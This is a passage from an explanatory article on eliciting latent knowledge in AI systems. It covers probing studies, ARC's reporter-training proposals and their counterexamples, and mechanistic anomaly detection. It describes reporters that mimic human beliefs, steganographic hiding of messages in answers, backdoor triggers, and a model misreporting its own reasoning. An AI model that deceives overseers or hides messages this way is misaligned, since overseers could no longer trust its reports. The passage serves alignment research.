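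Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found the same failure in more recent models. They taught models that certain relations are reversible by showing many facts in both orders, then tested them on the reverse of other facts that had appeared in only one order. With ordinary next-word training, accuracy was near 0%, including for Google's Gemma 3 4B on the three language datasets. Adding exercises in filling in hidden words raised Gemma's accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense words. If the exercises never hid the name that answers the reversed question, accuracy fell back to zero.

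The exercises seem to have made the model store the reversed fact separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a fact and its reverse had very different activations. In Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. A non-linear rule could still connect a fact to its reverse, but the simplest reading is that the training stored an answer the model had not derived, without teaching it to derive such answers.

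*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the failure to word order, because models trained on both orders understood the inverse relations. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) report a different network design that can reverse facts without training on both orders.

### Sums from many partial rules

Language models can spread the answer to an arithmetic problem across multiple neurons. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, do simple arithmetic. They found no general procedure for addition or subtraction. Most of the models' accuracy came from a small fraction of their neurons, each of which follows a rough rule. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180.

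A simplified calculation shows how such rules can combine. For 226 − 68, a rule that favours results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule that favours results ending in 8 reduces these to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule that favours results below 165 leaves only 158. The network adds up the support for each possible answer a:

score(a) = Σᵢ (activation of neuron i) × (support of neuron i for a),

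and the answer with the highest score wins. Unlike the bits in the parity example, most of these neurons are informative on their own.

In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated that the sum was in the low nineties, while another determined that it ends in 5, since 6 + 9 = 15. Together, these results gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model wrongly said it had used the method taught in school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

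These distributed answers are easy to recover because the network combines the pieces itself before it outputs the answer. A reporter can copy that final step or read the output. The difficult cases in ARC's report involve answers that the network doesn't have to assemble. The arithmetic studies show that trained networks spread information across many neurons, but they don't show that networks leave useful answers unassembled.

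### Predicting orbits without the law of force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' paths very accurately. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions of the force were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, they got complicated expressions that bore little resemblance to Newton's law and that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

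A network can predict an orbit without using forces. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a few past positions are enough to fit an ellipse and predict later positions.

Part of the missing answer is underived. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a planet's positions at three equally spaced times, its acceleration is approximately

(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / (time step)²,

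so a reporter could calculate it from positions that the network already has. But force is acceleration times mass, and the orbit of a light planet around a heavy star hardly depends on the planet's own mass. If the data don't reveal that mass in some other way, the size of the force is undetermined, and no reporter can recover it from the network and its observations.

The test shows only which quantities the network can easily learn to output after further training on a little data. A poor result is good evidence that the network doesn't have force as a ready-made variable, but a larger probe trained on more examples might still learn to compute the acceleration.

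### Networks that hold a complete belief

Other networks hold more than their next prediction requires. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes. Each process moves at random between a few hidden states and produces symbols that depend on those states. An ideal observer keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after every symbol. If b(i) is the probability of state i before symbol x appears, the new probability of state j is

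b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) · P(x and a move to j, given i) / P(x).

Suppose the vault's owner thinks there is an 80% chance that the diamond is present. With the camera from the earlier chain example, a picture of a diamond raises this probability to (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 88%. If there is a 10% chance that a thief takes the diamond before the next picture, the probability falls back to about 80%.

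Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal observer's beliefs for every sequence and trained a linear probe to predict them from the activations. In one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the probe recovered it. In another process, some different beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The probe could distinguish these beliefs only when given the activations from all the layers together, so the full belief was spread across the layers.

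This is the best evidence that a network trained only to predict can hold a full set of probabilities about hidden causes. But accurate prediction requires a network to track only the differences that affect future observations. If two hidden states will always lead to the same observations with the same probabilities, distinguishing them doesn't improve prediction. The lazy predictor's diamond is an example, because the sensors are permanently falsified.

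A transformer can access the earlier symbols each time it makes a prediction, so it doesn't need to represent a difference between them until that difference becomes relevant. The small transformers represented such differences early anyway. But Vafa and colleagues found signs that, in Othello, networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

### True answers behind false outputs

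A network can also hold the right answer while giving a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes systematic mistakes if "Bob" does. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 is "true".

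They trained linear probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The score they used, called AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. They then calculated

share recovered = (probe's score − low baseline) / (high baseline − low baseline).

The low baseline came from a probe trained on Bob's answers and the high one from a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 75% of the difference between the baselines on Bob's hard questions, and 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. The average baselines for hard questions were 0.53 and 0.87, so 75% is a score of about 0.79. At that score, the probe would rank a false statement above a true one about a fifth of the time.

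The mistake Bob makes when adding partly explains why the truth is available. To recognise that a sum's first digit is one too high, a model has to know roughly what the real sum is. This explanation doesn't work for every set of questions. In one set, the model has to say whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob decides by looking for words such as "not" and "never". He could do that without understanding either sentence, yet the same probe recovered 86% of the difference on this set, compared with 81% for addition.

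These results are encouraging for a reporter that reads stored answers. However, the models had learned to give correct answers for Alice, so they could already compute them. A predictor that never has to answer the question, such as one that only generates footage, might not learn to compute the answer.

In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on quirky versions of newer models. The probes were right 71.3% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 75.6% for Llama 3 70B. The paper's own method scored 83.1% and 87.4%, but it uses the correct answer to choose how to change the activations, so its higher scores are weak evidence that it could find an answer nobody knew.

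### Answers that are readable before the network can give them

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, followed small transformers as they learned eight tasks, such as copying digits, adding and determining parity. Billa saved the networks repeatedly during training and counted a task as learned once a network got at least half the answers right at three checkpoints in a row. At the last checkpoint before a task counted as learned, linear probes could often predict the correct output. A network with 85 million parameters answered medium-difficulty additions correctly 48% of the time, while the probe was right 84% of the time.

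These two figures are scored differently, as Billa explains. The model gets credit only if its whole answer is right, while the probe is scored on each digit or letter separately. For multiplication in this network, the probe got 77% of digits right. If its errors were independent, it would get all three digits of an answer right only about 46% of the time (0.77³). The network itself was right 47% of the time, so most or all of the apparent gap could come from the scoring.

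The scoring has an even larger effect on parity, where the answer is the word "ODD" or "EVEN". A probe that guesses the first letter at random but always completes the word correctly gets five of the seven letters right every time and the other two half the time, for a score of 6/7, or about 86%. Billa's probes scored between 87% and 94%, so some of them detected little or nothing about the parity itself.

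Copying provides better evidence. The same network copied all five digits correctly 26% of the time, while the probe predicted 96% of the tokens. If the probe's errors were independent, it would get all five digits right about 82% of the time. The probe used the final layer, which the network also converts to its output with a weighted sum. The information was therefore one weighted sum away from the output, but the network had not yet learned the right weights.

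Billa also cautions that the probe itself can learn part of the task. Probes for comparing two numbers did well even on networks with random parameters, because the probes could learn the few possible outputs from the structure of the input. Billa therefore concludes that the information is present, not that the network can use it. The studies of two-step questions also distinguish between having the information needed for an answer and being able to produce the answer.

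### Questions nobody can label

In all these experiments, the researchers could tell that an answer was missing because they already knew whom Lennon married, what 36 + 59 makes and which hidden state produced each symbol. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not use questions that defeat human experts, because they could not have measured whether the probes were right. Their "hard" questions are the hardest quarter of each set, such as sums with larger numbers, and people can still check the answers.

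Researchers can imitate the harder problem by hiding answers they know. In a design called sandwiching, people who know less than the model try to get correct answers from it, and experts who know more judge the results. This tests whether a method works without expert labels, but only on questions that some expert can answer, which excludes questions about a theft that uses physics unknown to people.

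Mallen and colleagues also applied two methods that learn without labels to all the questions together, using correct labels only to decide which end of the scale meant "true". On Bob's hard questions, these methods recovered 15% and 36% of the difference, compared with 75% for the best method trained on labelled easy questions.

Stored answers may also look more common than they are because of the questions chosen for these experiments. People write about spouses, sums and whether statements are true, so a language model often has to work out such answers to predict text. A model that predicts footage of a vault receives only the footage, which never states where the diamond is.

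These experiments include almost no answers that can change position. The link in a two-step question does change position with the wording, but the researchers wrote the questions, so they knew where to look.

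## Making the predictor work out the answer, or checking for tampering without it

A reporter attached to a finished predictor can use only what that predictor computes. During training, developers can try to make the predictor compute the answer and store it where a reporter can find it. A more radical alternative is to check only whether the predictor produced a forecast in the same way as forecasts that people already trust, without trying to extract the answer.

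### Training the predictor and the reporter together

The problem statement by Christiano and colleagues lets developers change both the network's design and its training, as long as training takes a similar amount of computation and the forecasts stay about as accurate. The simplest change is to train both parts at once to minimise

error on the footage + μ × error on the questions,

where μ sets how much the questions count.

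This then trains the predictor to compute answers it would otherwise skip. In the earlier chain example, training on questions about the diamond would favour the order of sums that computes the probability of the diamond being there as a step towards the forecast. If someone had checked the vault in person, the network could learn the missing probabilities from their labels, which could settle even an undetermined answer.

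Christiano hopes that learning a predictor and a translator together is not much harder than learning the predictor alone, since the translator may not need to grow faster than the predictor. Even if he is right, joint training could produce the wrong translator. People can label only the episodes they understand, and in those the diamond is where it appears to be. So adding a variable for what a viewer will believe lowers the error on the questions just as much as adding one for where the diamond is.

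Joint training may also make the human simulator easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues think a jointly trained reporter would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people. They would otherwise welcome faster learning, because it makes labelling errors less harmful. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn an honest reporter, developers can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. But Christiano and colleagues don't want to speed up learning by sharing parameters, because that could favour the human simulator.

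### Forcing the forecast through named variables

A network with a concept bottleneck first fills in variables that people have named, then computes its output from those variables alone. A network that identifies birds might have to predict wing colour and beak shape before it predicts the species. In the vault example, one part of the predictor would fill in variables such as "the diamond is on its pedestal", and another part would generate the footage from them.

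*ELK contest submission*, from the 2022 contest, replaces the fixed list with questions. The part that draws the footage must get its information by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language, and it learns which questions to ask through reinforcement learning. The reporter also trains on people's answers, so that its words keep their usual meanings. The entry argues that predicting the footage well in some training episodes requires a superhuman understanding of events. A reporter that gives only a person's understanding would make those predictions worse, so training should favour the direct translator.

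Whether this works depends on which variables the network can use. Suppose the network can predict exactly what the camera in the chain example will show, but the only variable it can pass on is "the diamond is there". If that variable is truthful, the second part can predict the picture with 95% accuracy when the diamond is there and 50% when it is gone. Its overall accuracy is 68.45%, no better than always predicting a picture of a diamond. If the variable instead means "the picture will show a diamond", the prediction is always right. Training on the footage therefore favours the wrong meaning, and the labelled episodes are consistent with it.

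With an added variable for whether the camera is accurate, an honest network can also forecast the picture perfectly. But a network could forecast equally well by using "the diamond is there" to mean that the picture shows a diamond, and always reporting that the camera is accurate. The honest network forecasts better only if later footage depends on the real diamond, for instance because someone weighs the vault's contents on camera. Even then, a network could give false answers about the diamond and pass on the truth through another variable that people can't check.

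Steganography is hiding a message in innocent-looking content. The Alignment Research Center found this problem in contest entries that would reward a reporter for helping another AI, for example to predict the footage. The reporter can encode information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Thirty such yes-or-no answers can encode any one of more than a billion messages.

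Entrants tried to prevent this by standardising the wording and requiring the answers to fit together. A reporter could still choose among several consistent stories and use the choice as its message. In episodes where tampering is plausible, the reporter may even be free to choose whether to say it happened. ARC was not sure that a reporter could send messages this way with a feasible amount of computation, so it awarded prizes to entries that only such a reporter could defeat.

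Other entries would have the predictor hand part of its work to an AI that reasons with the human model. The predictor does part of its computation, then translates its state into human concepts. The second AI draws further conclusions, which the predictor translates back and uses in its forecast. If the predictor described only what a person would believe, it would gain nothing from this, because it would already have done the human inference itself.

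However, the predictor can also get useful work out of the second AI without giving it an honest description. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor describes an imaginary computer in the corner of the room, running a calculation the predictor needs. In trying to work out what the computer will show, the second AI does the calculation. Evan Hubinger suggested a less far-fetched counterexample, in which the predictor describes what extra, imaginary cameras would show. These views would be accurate and helpful in training, but a sufficiently clever thief could fool the imaginary cameras too. The human variables would then hold what people would believe if they had more cameras.

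### A reporter for each stage of the predictor

A direct translator may be simpler than a human simulator while the predictor is still simple. Some contest entries therefore propose training a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, each a little more capable than the last, with a reporter R₁, R₂, … for each. They would penalise each reporter for how much it differs from the previous one, rather than for its length.

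Suppose that updating the translator takes 1,000 bits at each stage, while switching to a human simulator takes 50,000. After 100 stages the updates add up to 100,000 bits, so an ordinary penalty on length would favor the simulator. The penalty on changes would still favor the translator, because at every stage an update takes fewer bits than a switch. ARC compares this to the hope, which it finds common among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

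ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might at first simulate individual cells and later begin to track whole gliders as well. Its forecasts can change smoothly during this transition, for example if it averages the two methods and gives the new one a weight of 1% to begin with:

forecast = 0.99 × (forecast from cells) + 0.01 × (forecast from gliders).

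The translator can't change as smoothly, because it needs a complete set of definitions for the new variables even when the new method has a weight of 1%. If those definitions take 80,000 bits, adding a human simulator for the new method instead takes 30,000 fewer. The reporter would then translate honestly from the cells but imitate people when it uses the gliders. As the new method gains weight, more of the reporter's answers would come from the simulator.

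Developers might hope for intermediate methods that connect the old variables to the new ones. A predictor could also learn its own translation between cells and gliders, which the reporter could then use. ARC replies that if this translation is complicated, using the same number of bits to refine the new method may improve the predictor's forecasts more.

### Giving the reporter time to continue

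An answer that the predictor has not derived may need only a few more steps. Developers could give the reporter the predictor's parameters as well as its activations, and let the reporter continue the inference after the forecast. The extra computation could be small compared with the forecast, as in the earlier example where the reporter redoes 1% of the inference.

Giving a reporter extra time makes an honest answer possible, but the reporter can also use that time to imitate a more careful person. Some contest entries would train a reporter on judgments from people given more and more time to investigate, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objects that a reporter trained on judges with an hour, a day and a month might learn to imitate a judge with a century. It would then miss any tampering that such a judge would miss.

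The remaining work can also be harder than a few extra steps. A predictor might learn during a single episode, for instance by building a small model of how the objects in a particular room move. The reporter would then have to learn to translate that new model while answering the question. Christiano and colleagues point out that training a translator inside the reporter raises the original problem again, because the easiest way to train one may produce another human simulator.

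Since each of these methods can fail, Christiano and colleagues would use several if they had to protect a real system at short notice. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. If reporters that did well in training disagree, one that reports tampering a person would miss is probably right. But this works only if at least one reporter detects the tampering, and it would fail if training rewarded reporters for reporting tampering or for disagreeing.

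### Asking why the answers are consistent

Mechanistic anomaly detection grew out of another idea in the 2021 report, comparing a reporter's answers across many episodes. In one example, the vault's software repeatedly accesses a certain location in memory, which the predictor has learned is often the first step in corrupting the camera. When this happens, there is a 49% chance that the tampering succeeds and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the footage shows a safe diamond in about half of the episodes.

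People can see the memory accesses but don't know what they mean, so when the footage shows a diamond, they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely. A human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of episodes and a safe diamond in another 25%, but almost never both together. If the two were unrelated, it would report both in about 6% of episodes. The direct translator reports both in about 0.5% of episodes, as expected if the two are unrelated, since 1% of 49% is 0.49%.

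A dishonest reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the suspicious pattern disappeared. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested looking at why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. An honest reporter's answers might meet this expectation because the predictor represents the diamond at those two times with two strongly connected variables. A human simulator's answers would meet it because the simulator searches for stories that people find plausible. Training could then favour reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation inside the predictor.

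This was the approach they found most exciting in 2021, though they admitted they could not define a "reason". By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center was working almost entirely on a version that needs no reporter. It looks for the normal reason the predicted footage shows a diamond, then checks whether a new prediction shows one for the same reason.

### Estimating by presuming independence

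ARC hopes to express such reasons as heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from how a system works without proving that the estimate is right. These arguments treat quantities as independent until someone identifies a connection between them, and each new connection can change the estimate.

In the earlier example, two cameras have the same error rates, and each shows a diamond with probability 0.6845. How often do both show one?

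- If we presume that the cameras are independent, the estimate is 0.6845², or 46.9%.
- If we take into account that both depend on whether the barrier dropped, it rises to 48.9%.
- If we take into account that both depend on whether the diamond is there, it rises to 51.8%, which is the exact answer for this model.

The difference between the last estimate and the first is the covariance, a measure of how strongly the cameras vary together. It comes from the variation in the diamond:

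(0.95 − 0.5)² × 0.41 × 0.59 ≈ 0.049.

The difference of 0.45 is how much the diamond's presence raises the chance that a camera shows a diamond, and 0.41 × 0.59 is the variance of the diamond variable. The calculation therefore explains why the cameras agree as well as estimating how often they do. A researcher could get the same 51.8% by only counting pictures, but wouldn't learn the reason for the agreement.

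### Flagging tampering without a "diamond" variable

An explanation can refer to whatever variables the predictor uses, so nobody has to find one that means "diamond". If the predictor simulates atoms, the normal explanation for an unchanging picture is that light keeps reflecting off atoms that stay in the same arrangement. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames. The picture stays the same only because the thief made the replica to match, so the normal explanation no longer applies. ARC argues that it fails even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance that happens to restore the same arrangement.

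ARC suggests a toy version in the Game of Life. Two sensors are 50 cells apart on a diagonal, and in every trusted case where the second fires 200 steps after the first, a single glider travelled between them. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same delay. The readings match, but the sequence of live cells that normally connects the sensors is missing. A detector could flag this without a variable for "glider".

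The method could also help when the predictor has not derived the answer. When the network in the chain example sums out the diamond variable, it still adds separate products for pictures with and without a diamond. These contribute 0.3895 and 0.295 to the forecast of 0.6845, so a detector that traced the forecast back to them could find that 43% of it comes from cases where the diamond is gone. A network that learned the two values of τ directly from footage has no separate products to trace. If the answer is undetermined in this way, neither anomaly detection nor a reporter can recover it.

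A real explanation will combine many mechanisms, and some rare ones may be bad. ARC's proposed test works roughly as follows:

1. Find an explanation for why the footage usually shows a safe diamond in a set of trusted cases.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of those cases that could involve tampering.
3. Consider every subset of the mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect in the trusted cases.
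4. For a new forecast, find the subset that accounts for the least of it. If that is too little, treat the forecast as suspicious.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted cases because nobody tried to steal it (90%), because a shutter stopped the thief (9.9%) or because of undetected tampering (0.1%). With ε at 0.2%, every acceptable subset must include the first two mechanisms, but some leave out the tampering. A new forecast therefore passes the test if it depends on the shutter but fails if it depends on tampering.

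The subsets must consist of whole mechanisms. If a subset could leave out any individual case, some acceptable subset would always leave out the new case, and every forecast would fail.

### Good plans with unusual causes

If the shutter had stopped a thief in only 0.1% of the trusted cases, an acceptable subset could leave the shutter out too, and the test would flag a successful defence. A defence absent from the trusted cases would also look abnormal. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that, under this method, a creative way of protecting the diamond may look as suspicious as tampering. Vaniver, commenting on the center's post, thought that the important cases were typically those where we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

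ARC's suggested fix uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Familiar and new defences both affect the sensors by keeping the diamond in place, while tampering affects them by another route. The test could therefore look for the earliest point shared by the normal causes of both readings, and accept anything that acts through that point.

The explanation would have to account for both each sensor's reading in the new case and the sensors' agreement in the trusted cases. A new defence passes this test because both readings depend on the diamond, which also explains the usual agreement. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the explanation can account for each reading separately and still leave their agreement unexplained. ARC found this fix plausible for simple explanations like the covariance calculation above, but set it aside until it had a better definition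 of an explanation. The fix also requires the predictor to represent something that the sensors share. The predictor may not do this if the tampering is permanent and it has stopped tracking the diamond.

### Finding explanations and telling them apart

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding the explanations as the main technical risk. Finding them could take as much work as the inference the method was meant to avoid, and the hardness results for inference and circuit discovery rule out a method that is efficient in every case. But developers can reuse an explanation of the trusted cases, whereas a reporter may have to redo the inference for every question. The developers would still have to trace each new forecast to see whether the explanation applies.

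In 2022, ARC had ideas for finding explanations but knew of cases where those ideas failed. It thought that in those cases, training might not produce a direct translator even if people could label every question correctly. If so, the difficulty would affect any solution to ELK, not just this one.

Someone could also make a network impossible to explain. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. In its 2026 account of its research, ARC proposes to avoid this problem by recording each new piece of the network's structure as it forms during training.

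Two mechanisms can be hard to distinguish even with an explanation, as a simple test for prime numbers illustrates. To test n, choose a smaller number a, compute aⁿ⁻¹ and check whether dividing it by n leaves a remainder of 1. Every prime passes. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a that shares no factor with it. The output is the same for a different reason, and repeating the test with more such values of a won't reveal the difference. Mathematicians had to discover better tests that do distinguish 561 from a prime. A vault owner might need a comparable discovery to distinguish a real diamond from a new kind of tampering.

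### Tests on language models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tried a more practical version on "quirky" language models like those described earlier. It used many kinds of internal features and scoring rules to flag test cases that differed substantially from trusted training cases, without first explaining the model's behaviour. Some detectors distinguished the two groups very well on some tasks, but none was effective on all of them. According to the paper, such methods may be useful where mistakes are not too serious, but high-stakes uses will need further advances.

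These tasks are also easier than the vault. A detector might detect an unfamiliar name in the prompt, which is the usual trigger for a quirky model's mistakes, without detecting any change in how the model reaches its answer. Skilled tampering might not come with such a clue.

ARC proposed a similar experiment in which an attacker trains a network to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in its input. The defender has clean data and must recognise inputs that contain the trigger. ARC considers this a better target for experiments than ELK itself, because current networks already pose hard anomaly detection problems but not hard cases of ELK. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) records a visitor's impression that ELK made sense philosophically but was also hard to turn into experiments on current models.

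### ARC's turn to estimation

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on whether it can explain networks at all. Its work centres on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that you should be able to estimate anything about a system at least as well by analysing how it works as by running it on random inputs.

ARC illustrates the difference with whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average value by sampling, you might check 1,000 random numbers. If their values add up to 40, your estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's alternative is to presume that the two values are equally common and that knowing one number's value doesn't help you predict another's. You start with an estimate of zero and adjust it only for the numbers you have checked, without assuming that the rest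 resemble them. This gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

The same caution applies to a network that behaves well in every test but might behave differently elsewhere. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) attempts to estimate how often networks produce very rare outputs, describes methods that use the network's internals and beat simple sampling. ARC has since developed an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks. It calculates statistics such as averages and covariances for each layer from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. On average over random weights, it estimates the network's mean output more efficiently than sampling. ARC has also found methods that compete with sampling for several problems involving products of random quantities, and has launched a public contest to improve its estimates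 for random networks.

The method has trouble with trained networks because training gives them structure that random ones lack. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to describe that structure and supply the description to the estimator as advice, but it said in 2026 that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as challenging tests for attempts to explain networks completely, while current language models can have more than a trillion parameters.

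Mechanistic anomaly detection is now mostly on hold at ARC. Mike Winer writes in his 2026 account that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, although many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC currently plans to estimate how often a network would cause a catastrophe and then train the network to lower that estimate, with anomaly detection as an optional addition.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and set out the plan's odds in *Returning to ARC*. The plan bets that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Christiano considers the first very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance that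 ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
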